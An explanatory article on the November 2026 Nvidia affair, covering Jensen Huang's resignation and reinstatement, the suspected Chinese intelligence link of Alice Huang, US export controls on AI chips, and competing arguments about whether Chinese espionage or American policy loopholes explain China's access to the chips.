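# The Jensen Huang Case and the Debate over Chinese Espionage for American AI Chips

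## What happened at Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia, an American company, designs processors for training and running AI systems and is the world's most valuable chipmaker. Jensen Huang co-founded it and led it for 33 years. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, six days after a newspaper reported that US intelligence agencies suspected a woman he had had a relationship with of working for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and President Donald Trump said publicly that he had persuaded the directors to do so.

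The woman is Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware. She remains a suspected agent, as no court or published inquiry has established that she worked for the MSS. The Chinese government denies running any operation against Jensen Huang. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at about $4.8 billion and notes that US authorities suspected the company of helping Chinese customers evade US restrictions on AI chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Her connection to the company turned the story into a policy dispute, because there was already a debate in Washington about how China obtains those chips.

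### The resignation

In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CSET researchers William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang trace the first reporting to a New York Times article of 29 October, five days before the US midterm elections. The story grew after the vote, when the same newspaper reported the suspected link to the MSS on 6 November. According to Castro, investigators thought that Alice Huang might have cultivated the relationship to gather information about Nvidia.

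The board responded on Sunday 8 November. In a short statement from Nvidia, the directors said they had confidence in Huang and had referred the matter to a committee of independent members with outside lawyers. They added that they had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised", which can only reflect what they had heard by the day the inquiry opened. In an email to staff the same day, Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologized for having been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate. According to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, on 10 November to run the investigation.

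The directors' confidence in Huang did not last the week. By Wednesday 11 November, American media were reporting that the board was preparing to remove him after new accusations of infidelity, according to AFP's *Nvidia preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang*. On Thursday he resigned as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones, former head of the chip-design software firm Synopsys, as its first board chair. The announcement thanked Huang at some length but gave no reason for his departure.

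Jones gave the reason on Tuesday 17 November, when he opened a call with analysts about the quarterly results. *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, by Hanson, reports him saying that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing personal behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". A Reuters report of the same day, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026), lists two relationships with Nvidia employees besides the one with Alice Huang. By the board's account, he left over workplace rules, not espionage. Jones said he would take no questions about the resignation or the investigation, and none of the eight analysts who spoke asked about Huang by name.

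That morning Huang had offered in a post on X to return if the directors thought it best. Jones answered that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The board had already hired a search firm, Heidrick & Struggles. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of being the next chief executive. Earlier that day the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls, its first big governance change since Huang left.

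### The return, and Trump's part in it

Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, that Trump started working for Huang's reinstatement almost as soon as Huang resigned. Vice President JD Vance made the president's case to the directors over the weekend of 21 and 22 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company days before, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped to persuade them. Lutnick was an unusual advocate in the choice of Nvidia's chief executive because his department polices the company's exports. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump himself dialled into a board meeting. The directors voted on Sunday evening and announced the result on Monday 23 November.

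"I spoke to them," Trump told CNBC that day. "And I convinced them." He explained that Huang carried a "vast amount of knowledge in his brain" and that a Chinese firm might have hired him. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had played a part, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." Trump also had money at stake. His financial disclosure put his Nvidia holdings at between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from roughly $1 million a year earlier. The White House says that outside institutions manage the portfolio with computer models that copy recognised indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence it. Members of both parties immediately criticised the intervention.

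Nvidia published the board's reasons for its unanimous vote in the release of 23 November. After a series of meetings with Huang, the board was satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. It was also confident, based on what senior US officials had told it, that his return posed no national security risk.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the directors took the officials' word while their own investigation was still running. Only six days earlier, Reuters had reported that US intelligence agencies were still trying to work out how close Alice Huang's ties to the MSS were and what she might have passed on. When Trump described his administration's assurance, he added "at least with everything we know", a qualification the board left out. The assurance may still have been right, since the officials may have had evidence they could not publish, but outsiders cannot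 check it. The directors' release also did not return to the code of conduct, which Jones had given as the reason for the resignation.

Nvidia was under more supervision when Huang returned than when he had left. Jones stayed on as chair, and the investigation was to be completed. The new committee on national security and export controls was hiring its own counsel, and Nvidia began searching for its first chief compliance officer.

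On 1 December, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours, and he told them he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). The next day, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted parts of Huang's testimony when he spoke to the House investigators, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026). On 3 December, a Senate committee questioned Huang more harshly about chips diverted to China, his relationships and the decision to reinstate him, and its members talked of subpoenaing directors. Some governance experts, investors and industry insiders told Reuters afterwards that he would find it hard to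 stay, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). On 4 December, he was still chief executive and the board's investigation was still open.

### The market reaction

People who argue about the case often cite the losses of Nvidia's shareholders, usually without dates. The dates matter because the share price moved sharply in both directions within two weeks.

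Nvidia's stock opened 12% or 14% lower on the morning of the resignation, depending on the news agency, but by midday it was down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Castro, writing the same day, put American investors' losses at hundreds of billions of dollars but did not say from which day he counted. At the close on 17 November, the shares were down about 17% for the year and the company was worth roughly $3.8 trillion. The shares rose 4.5% in late trading that evening on a good sales forecast, then fell again. By Friday 20 November, the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year. On 23 November, with Huang back, Nvidia closed 31.5% higher, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says he persuaded Nvidia to reinstate Huang*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7% that day.

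A rise of 31.5% cancels out a fall of about 24%, so any estimate of what the affair cost shareholders depends heavily on whether the period measured ends before or after that Monday.

Some of the jump surely reflected the value investors placed on Jensen Huang, but they had other worries that month. AsiaOne mentions unease about AI spending, which the Democrats' victory in the midterms had increased, and doubts about Nvidia's practice of financing its own customers. Investors also learn more from a president's support for a company than who will run it. Nvidia's business showed no damage in the period. Revenue in the quarter to 25 October more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, and Kress's team forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, more than analysts expected.

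### Export controls, diversion and remote access

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, which cover advanced AI chips. Castro says the aim is to keep such chips from the Chinese military. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence. Whether a sale is lawful therefore depends on the chip, the country and the end user. The end user is the hardest to check, because a chip can change hands after the paperwork is finished.

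The chip that comes up most often in the debate is the H200, an Nvidia processor for data centres that is no longer the company's best. In a rule published on 15 January 2026 the US government relaxed the licensing of H200 sales to China, so that Nvidia could hope to sell it there to civilian customers. The relaxation had limits. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, a commentary written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, lists them:

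- The restrictions on organisations that Washington had already blacklisted stayed in force.
- Military and military-intelligence users could not receive the chips.
- Certain restricted parties could not use them by remote access either.

An H200 in China may therefore be legal or a sign of a violation, depending on where it is found. The commentary cites Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military links and has been on the US blacklist since 2001. The university recorded buying two H200s through a Chinese supplier in October 2026. Tian and his co-writers reasonably ask what authorisation, if any, covered that sale, but the procurement record alone does not show this.

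The January rule did not necessarily lead to sales. According to Castro, the Chinese authorities discouraged their companies from buying the H200 that same month, and Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China in its forecast of 17 November. The US government also had a financial interest in such trade, because Trump had secured it 15% of Nvidia's revenue from sales of older chips to China under an earlier deal.

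A Chinese developer who wants better chips than the licences allow can get access to them in two broad ways. The first is diversion, in which controlled chips go to a buyer or country other than the one declared. For example, a distributor might order servers for a data centre in Malaysia, take delivery, and ship them on to Shenzhen. Diversion that breaks criminal law is smuggling. The second is remote access, in which the servers stay in Malaysia and the developer in Shenzhen rents time on them over the internet.

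An inspector who counts the machines at the Malaysian site has some chance of catching diversion, because machines will be missing, but will find nothing wrong if the customer is renting, because every server will be at its documented location. Rules on shipping goods do not by themselves cover the rental of computing power, so members of Congress have proposed a separate law on it. The H200 rule already dealt with remote access for one chip and some users. By mid-November the administration had also tightened its licensing for chip shipments to Southeast Asia and for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, AsiaOne reports.

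### Five matters that the case mixes together

Hannas and Chang, in their piece for CSET, object that commentary on the case conflates five things: intelligence collection, the evasion of export controls, the illicit transfer of technology, commercial conflicts of interest and personal misconduct. Such commentary easily moves from "a suspected agent got close to the head of Nvidia" to "China is stealing American chips". The five can overlap, but each needs its own evidence and falls to different authorities with different remedies. Proof of an attempted intelligence operation would therefore not show that anyone had stolen technology or that export controls had failed.

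In intelligence collection, a foreign service tries to find something out, in this case through a person close to Huang. The evidence would be in Alice Huang's dealings with the MSS, such as any instructions she received or reports she sent. Finding it is the job of counterintelligence, which detects and blocks foreign spying. An operation like this can be real even if it yields nothing useful.

People who evade export controls are trying to get the hardware. Investigators look at shipping papers, serial numbers and stock counts, and BIS officials and federal prosecutors act on what they find. A middleman who wants to profit from scarce servers can evade the controls without a spy's help.

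Theft of technology is also different from smuggling, because a smuggled chip lets its owner run AI models but does not provide the designs and know-how needed to make another one. The board's statement that it had no reason to think Nvidia's secrets were compromised concerns this kind of theft, not whether Nvidia's customers were sending chips on to China.

If Alice Huang was only the businesswoman she appeared to be, with no link to the MSS, Jensen Huang would still have had a possible conflict of interest. He would have had a private tie to an executive of a company that was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products while supply was short and US authorities had doubts about the buyer. To judge the conflict, the board's lawyers would need to know whether Megaspeed got better terms, faster deliveries or lighter scrutiny than other customers, and whether Jensen Huang played any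 part in it.

Finally, personal misconduct is mostly a matter for the company. Its code of conduct covers relationships with employees, and the board decides how to respond to a breach. The basic facts are hardly in dispute, since Huang wrote in his post of 17 November that he "did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA".

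## The view that the case exposes a Chinese campaign to get American chips

Many commentators see the affair and the suspected smuggling as parts of one Chinese effort. The Economist argued in a leader (an unsigned editorial) of 18 November 2026, "America must get serious about Chinese chip spying", that the upheaval at Nvidia exposes China's scramble for American AI technology through both smuggling and espionage. This summary is based only on the leader's headline and thesis, not its text.

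Shane Harris of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *China's Intelligence Coup in the AI War* (2026), wrote that China had worked for years "to spy its way to AI dominance" and may have had its greatest success with Jensen Huang. The New York Times published an analysis by David Sanger on 3 December, the day of Huang's Senate hearing. RealClearPolitics lists it as *Nvidia Spy Scandal Revealed the AI Arms Race of Our Time* (2026), a headline that suggests the analysis also treats the scandal as a sign of something larger.

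Alice Huang is under suspicion as an agent, Megaspeed is under suspicion over export controls, and she became close to the man whose firm designs the chips. This view is attractive because a single purpose would explain all of this better than chance does. But business could also explain why she became close to him, since anyone who buys scarce chips has reason to get close to the seller.

### The commentators' arguments

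Rich Lowry, a conservative columnist who edits the magazine National Review, makes the case at most length. Lowry (2026), in *Almost unfathomable, and still ongoing*, argues that China's use of underhanded means is the one unsurprising part of the Nvidia story. He dates the effort to 1979, when the United States and China normalised relations. He lists the methods China has used since:

- hacking, and the physical theft of technology
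- Chinese employees of American firms, and American employees of Chinese subsidiaries
- students and universities
- joint ventures and the purchase of American companies
- pressure on firms to share technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

Lowry writes that the MSS has made "counter-blockade" work a top priority, by which he means helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. He quotes the minister, Chen Yixin, on the need to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to advance AI. Alice Huang's company rented Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers, and her business partner, Kang Wei, was building a $9 billion data-centre network in China with government backing. Lowry concludes that the ministry would have been failing at its job if it did not have a hold over both of them. He infers this from what the MSS would want, and he admits that people still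 debate whether Alice Huang was formally a spy.

In *Spy vs. AI*, the business commentator Scott Galloway (2026) argues that China isn't unusual. He says every great economic power has stolen technology, because inventing things is slow, costly and uncertain. Monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China for the Byzantine emperor in the sixth century. A Scottish botanist took China's tea plants and production secrets for the British East India Company in the 1840s. The United States did the same when a British mill worker memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine and sailed to America, where cotton production rose sixtyfold within a decade.

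Galloway uses history to explain China's motive without relying on a theory about communism or the Chinese national character. But if every rising power steals, a suspicious approach to Nvidia could come from several countries, which weakens the inference to China. He responds by citing an analysis of cases since 1996, in which China benefited from espionage against American companies 80% of the time. The sample consists of breaches that became public and cases that prosecutors brought, so it partly reflects where American investigators chose to look. Galloway adds that revenue at the targeted businesses fell by about 40% within five years, but he gives no figure for similar firms that weren't targeted.

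National Review published two separate arguments. The first is an 11 November editorial, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Alleged China Spy Ties Raise National Security Concerns* (2026), which argues that China's apparent efforts to get the chips are themselves the case for not selling them to China. It rejects Jensen Huang's claim that withholding chips pushes the Chinese to develop their own, arguing that they will try anyway. The editorial leaves the espionage allegation to the investigations and warns Washington against wrecking a company it depends on.

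The other argument came six days later in *Don't Give Chips to China* (2026), an episode of National Review's podcast. A panellist identified as Jim calls it pedantic to argue over whether Alice Huang was "*technically* a spy". He says the reports were very clear that she had been reporting back to the Chinese. His claim is too strong, since US agencies had not yet settled the question.

Still, he has a point about the harm. If she passed on something that Nvidia needed to keep secret, the damage would be the same whether or not the MSS paid her. Whether she was an agent matters more for the claim that there was a campaign. If the MSS sent her to Jensen Huang, that would be evidence of a state plan to reach him. But if she was a businesswoman who began a relationship for her own reasons and later answered an official's questions about it, the case would show only that the ministry took advantage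 of an opportunity.

### The argument they share

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but between them they rely on four premises:

1. China needs advanced American AI chips.
2. Chinese companies cannot yet make chips as good.
3. The Chinese state has a long record of acquiring foreign technology covertly.
4. Through Alice Huang, it had a route to the head of Nvidia.

Proponents of this view infer that the events at Nvidia were part of a state effort to get the chips. The premises could all be true and the conclusion false, so the argument succeeds only if such an effort is the best explanation of the facts. The premise about past covert acquisition is thoroughly documented, but each of the others is partly documented and partly inferred.

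### Whether China needs the chips

Chinese buyers certainly want Nvidia's chips, which were at the centre of the AI race between the United States and China well before the scandal, according to PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026). Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, was a client of Megaspeed, according to National Review's editors, and the university purchase that Tian and his co-writers cite suggests military demand too.

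The Chinese government's behaviour is harder to reconcile with this view, because it has turned away legal imports of American chips and so doesn't look desperate for them. Months before it turned away the H200, Beijing had opened a security investigation into the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, that amounted to an import ban, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. In April 2026 DeepSeek, the company behind China's best-known AI model, announced that it was turning to chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

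This could still be consistent with a covert campaign. Beijing might want to guarantee Huawei a home market while letting a few leading laboratories get the best foreign hardware by other means. Or the officials who run industrial policy and those who run the MSS might want different things. Lowry doesn't mention the import restrictions, so he offers no explanation. Chen's sentence about blockades also supports Lowry's argument less than he suggests, because it states a goal but no method. A minister could "struggle against blockades" by funding Chinese chip factories. Lowry adds the claim that the ministry helps companies smuggle, and he gives no source for it.

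The premise that Chinese firms cannot make equal chips has less support in these writings. National Review puts Nvidia's share at about 90% of the chips used to train AI and 70% of those used to run large language models, but market share doesn't show what Chinese engineers can build. The demand for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips is better evidence, since few firms would go to that trouble if they could buy an equal product at home. But they would do the same if Huawei's chips were good but scarce. DeepSeek's move suggests that at least one leading developer finds Huawei's chips usable for some work, unless it moved under political pressure.

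### The record of covert acquisition

This is the commentators' best-supported claim. Lowry draws his recommendations from a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, and ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) supplies much of the detail his column leaves out. Some of the cases it describes ended in convictions. Yu Long, who had worked at United Technologies' research centre, tried to fly to China in 2014 with documents about F-22 and F-35 fighter engines, and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola and then at Eastman Chemical, took the secrets of a food-packaging coating that had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

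There is also good evidence that the state directs much of the hacking. The United States indicted five officers of a Chinese military unit in 2014 for breaking into American companies, and in 2021 it charged people connected with the MSS's Hainan branch over a seven-year campaign.

But Lowry's opening example is weak. He writes that the Chinese began "ripping off" McDonnell Douglas, the American aircraft maker, as soon as relations were normalised. ITIF describes Chinese officials demanding, as a condition of doing business, the company's technology and the right to build ever larger parts of its aircraft in Chinese factories. The know-how later turned up in Chinese fighters. McDonnell may have made a bad deal, but it knew what it was handing over. A history that includes open deals as well as theft will go back further, and look more uniform, than a history of covert acquisition alone.

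The proven cases ITIF cites also differ from the Nvidia affair in what people took and how. Long and You were engineers who took designs and recipes they had access to at work. Neither case involved cultivating a chief executive or smuggling finished goods.

### What the count of 224 incidents includes

To support his case, Galloway cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, of 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to 2023. The figure is accurate, and CSIS says it far exceeds the number for any other country, including Russia. How useful it is in an argument about chips depends on what CSIS chose to count.

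The survey counts covert influence operations and cases in which Chinese intelligence officers or their agents illicitly acquired information. It leaves out attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China, more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, and spying on American firms and people in China. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), lists 152 incidents and also excludes a further 50 smuggling cases.

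The count therefore supports only half of The Economist's thesis. CSIS could add one incident to its list if investigators confirmed that the MSS had sent Alice Huang to Jensen Huang, but not if they confirmed that Megaspeed had diverted thousands of chips to China. Renting servers abroad, which is lawful with some exceptions, would not count either. The list also does not measure how many chips China has obtained. Senators were still pressing Jensen Huang for numbers in December, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

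The incidents also vary widely in scale. One entry is the theft of trade secrets about rice seeds from an agricultural firm, while another covers the designs of at least seven weapons systems, including the Patriot PAC-3 missile and the Black Hawk helicopter. Two entries for May 2014 seem to overlap, because one concerns hackers who stole 2,907 emails from the aluminium company Alcoa and the other concerns the military unit whose indicted officers had targeted Alcoa. Some entries rest on allegations. Counting the entries gives a rough idea of how often such incidents come to light, but not of how much China gained.

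Where the compilers could identify the people and the purpose, they found that:

- 49% of incidents directly involved employees of the Chinese military or government, and 41% involved private Chinese citizens;
- 46% were cyber espionage;
- 54% aimed at commercial technology and 29% at military technology.

These figures alone do not support Lowry's claim of a "comprehensive campaign of the Chinese government." Around half of the incidents were directly linked to the state. Private citizens may also have been acting for the state, or for a competitor or themselves. CSIS notes that when Xi Jinping took power, he clamped down on army units that appeared to be stealing commercial technology for their own profit, so even some official theft was not national policy.

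The best sign of central control in the survey is that reported incidents fell sharply after Xi agreed with President Barack Obama in 2015 that their governments would not conduct or support hacking for commercial advantage. Incidents rebounded within a year, but if the thieves had all been freelancers, Xi's promise should have made little difference. Neither Lowry nor Galloway mentions this episode. Another explanation for the drop, which ITIF quotes from Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the hackers may have become better at hiding.

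Galloway also points out that more than two-thirds of the incidents came after Xi took office. The average rose from roughly 5 a year to 14. CSIS cautions that some of the growth may come from greater attention and Washington's greater willingness to name China. It also calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like" and thinks it probably understates the problem. Both cautions are reasonable, since secret operations are counted only after someone exposes them.

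### From the record to this case

Given the record, Chinese intelligence would very likely want a source close to the head of Nvidia. The record also makes the alleged method believable. CSIS notes that when China recruits agents by traditional means, it usually uses sex or money. The CSIS list includes an American arrested for passing classified information to a Chinese national he was romantically involved with.

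The 224 past incidents can't show whether Alice Huang was that source, because nobody has counted the Chinese businesspeople who dealt with American executives over the same period and did nothing wrong. Known spies are very rare in the population as a whole. According to the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents a year turned out to have committed espionage or a related offence between 1990 and 2019, six times the rate for native-born Americans. That figure doesn't apply to Alice Huang, who worked in a trade the MSS cares about and knew a man it would very much want access to. The starting odds for someone in her position are far higher, but nobody knows by how much.

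So the conclusion has to rest on evidence about her. Lowry cites a New York Times report that she was in touch with an MSS officer from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. A later Times report, summarised in Raw Story's *Spy scandal that engulfed Trump White House takes a dark turn* (2026), says that several Megaspeed executives also had such contacts. If these reports are accurate, the case rests on much more than general suspicion.

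But Lowry undercuts them a little by arguing that the MSS has a hold on many people like her, and that a 2017 Chinese law obliges every citizen and organisation to cooperate with intelligence work. The more common such contact is, the less it shows about any one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 Chinese executives work in the chip trade and the MSS has told two of them to cultivate Americans. If the MSS keeps in touch with only four executives, including those two, then learning that an executive is in touch with it raises the chance that she is one of the two from 2% to 50%. If it keeps in touch with 40, the chance rises only to 5%. Knowing what the officer asked her to do would be far more informative than knowing that they talked.

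Commentators also disagree about the purpose of such an operation. In *China is outshining the US at the spy game*, John Feng (2026), Newsweek's China editor, accepts that Beijing was behind the approach but thinks its purpose was to influence Huang covertly and perhaps to compromise him, not to steal. He adds that China would gain from the uproar in Washington if the operation came to light.

Megaspeed was already buying huge quantities of Nvidia hardware, which fits Feng's version better than the chip-campaign version. It is not obvious what a relationship with the chief executive would have added, except perhaps priority in the queue or less scrutiny. Influence over Huang's public positions would have been more valuable. In October, he told Bloomberg that the United States had made a mistake over the Chinese market that would be "hard to unwind", according to *Jensen Huang's defense of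 China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026). But the head of a company that wants to sell chips to China would be expected to think so anyway, so his opinion alone is not evidence that anyone influenced him.

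## The view that Nvidia and Washington are more to blame than Chinese spies

A second group of commentators thinks the alleged operation made little difference to how many chips China got. They argue that Chinese developers got American chips mainly because the US government left legal routes open and Nvidia was eager to sell. They think the affair exposed this problem, which would exist even if Jensen Huang had never met Alice Huang.

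This argument predates the scandal. *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), a think-tank commentary, called the company potentially one of the foremost threats to American security more than a year before Huang resigned. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. No newspaper had yet reported the Alice Huang story, so neither source could have relied on it.

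### Why they set the spy question aside

In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that Alice Huang was a spy between 50% and 95%, and sees little value in refining the estimate. He argues that Jensen Huang knew she was central to diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips, which would make the relationship a scandal whether or not she also reported to the MSS. Mowshowitz quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, who calls her recruitment "a tertiary issue", less important than the fact that she was a large customer and that her company allegedly smuggled chips.

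This reasoning only works if the diversion is better established than the spying. Mowshowitz writes as though the diversion were proved, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December. Bloomberg reported on 13 November that banned Nvidia chips were installed in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang. That is some physical evidence of diversion, but it doesn't show what Jensen Huang knew about how the chips got there.

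Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques avoid this difficulty by setting aside both Megaspeed and the spy question. They rely on the purchasing records of Chinese institutions with military links, and on a criminal case over servers from Super Micro, an American company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that when Super Micro's auditors visited a customer in Southeast Asia in August 2025, the thousands of servers they saw were nonworking dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China. The conspirators allegedly showed dummies to Commerce Department inspectors too, using a hair dryer to swap labels and serial-number stickers.

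The three writers consider it "beyond dispute" that smugglers have shipped restricted chips to China. This claim is premature where it relies on an indictment, even a very detailed one. They also suggest that Nvidia may have failed to monitor its supply chain. But a reseller could have deceived the company, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived auditors and inspectors. A diverted chip is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia was careless. Warnings that the company received and ignored would be much stronger evidence.

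Brian Phillips focuses more on how the AI industry talks about China than on export enforcement. In The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026), he notes that industry leaders call China a mortal threat and say American laboratories must therefore press ahead despite the risks. Meanwhile, the industry's leading chip company was supplying China. He concludes that the argument about a race with China is a wild exaggeration, "if not an outright lie".

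Phillips relies on a claim by Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's AI adviser, that no one has trained a Chinese AI model on Chinese chips. Buchanan says China's leading models were all trained on chips that their developers smuggled, rented remotely or bought with Trump's permission. Taken literally, the first claim is false, because Huawei's engineers trained a large model, Pangu Ultra, on the company's own chips and published a paper about it in 2025. The claim may still be roughly right about the best Chinese models.

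However, the industry is divided over chip sales to China, so the charge of hypocrisy fails. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Someone who holds that position can consistently warn about China. A rival that depends on American chips can also be dangerous as long as it keeps getting them. Phillips is more convincing when he suggests that the race is partly a result of American choices.

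### Washington's part

Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticize the government in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. They argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". This criticism holds only if the loopholes exist and officials knew about them and defended them.

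The loopholes did exist. One was remote access, which Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, describes as Megaspeed's key business. The rules on purchases may also have had a gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports officials' concern that Chinese firms had used their overseas subsidiaries to acquire Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200.

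Officials also knew about the gap. That report dates from June 2026, when new guidance was meant to close it. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The newspapers reported on Alice Huang almost three months later.

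It is harder to show that Washington defended the loopholes, because officials disagreed. Press reports that Stuttaford cites describe considerable conflict within the administration, with the Commerce Department favouring a more lenient approach. On 13 November, Bessent said of the Treasury's push to blacklist Megaspeed that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later the administration produced a new rule, nominally from Commerce, but its text stated, very unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

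The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that AI chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China access to significant computing power. It also requires one for any export of such chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Judging by who wrote the rule, Commerce would probably not have gone so far on its own. The rule's date suggests that the scandal led to it within days, after months of review had not.

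So Scissors and Wong's charge fits Commerce better than it fits Washington as a whole. Public Citizen's *TIMELINE*, a chronology from the consumer advocacy group, names the department in its title and accuses Lutnick's officials of mishandling the smuggling scandal. Some critics suspect a financial motive, and Lutnick's family finances are under separate scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). A more ordinary possible explanation is that Commerce promotes American exports as well as restricting them, which gives its officials a reason to be lenient even if no one influences them improperly.

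Some of what critics call loopholes was open policy. The administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and relaxed licensing for the H200 in January 2026. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Those approvals may have been unwise, but Nvidia was not evading the controls when it made sales that the government had licensed.

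### Nvidia's lobbying

Mowshowitz accuses Nvidia of a "long running and brutal lobbying and influence campaign" to sell China as many advanced chips as possible, and to let China get others through smuggling and remote access. The first part of the accusation is largely public record, because Huang argued openly for such sales for years. Nvidia also publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act.

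By September 2025, Trump administration officials were making the same argument as Nvidia about the benefits of selling to China, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Successful lobbying may be one reason, but the administration also had its own reasons to like the argument, including its share of the revenue. Not everyone in Trump's party accepted the argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, opposed lifting the ban on the H20.

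Mowshowitz also cites a post by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as evidence that Nvidia covertly promoted chip sales to China. If Nvidia hid its role, the public had less chance to discount the message. Still, evidence that Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell doesn't establish that it helped smugglers, and a company with that permission has less need of them.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The most serious evidence about Nvidia's dealings with the government concerns a single email, which The New York Times reported on 9 November. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), BIS had spent months investigating whether Megaspeed was smuggling Nvidia chips to China when the work suddenly stopped.

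Stanciuc (2026) summarises the sequence in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, wrote to the agents on the Megaspeed case and said Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official who reports to Lutnick, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and took over the case later that year.

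Companies often talk to Commerce agents about matters that involve them, but Nvidia alarmed the agents by invoking their superior's name. Some officials thought Kessler's contact with the company had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Times's sources say the case was moved to protect it from any suggestion of undue influence.

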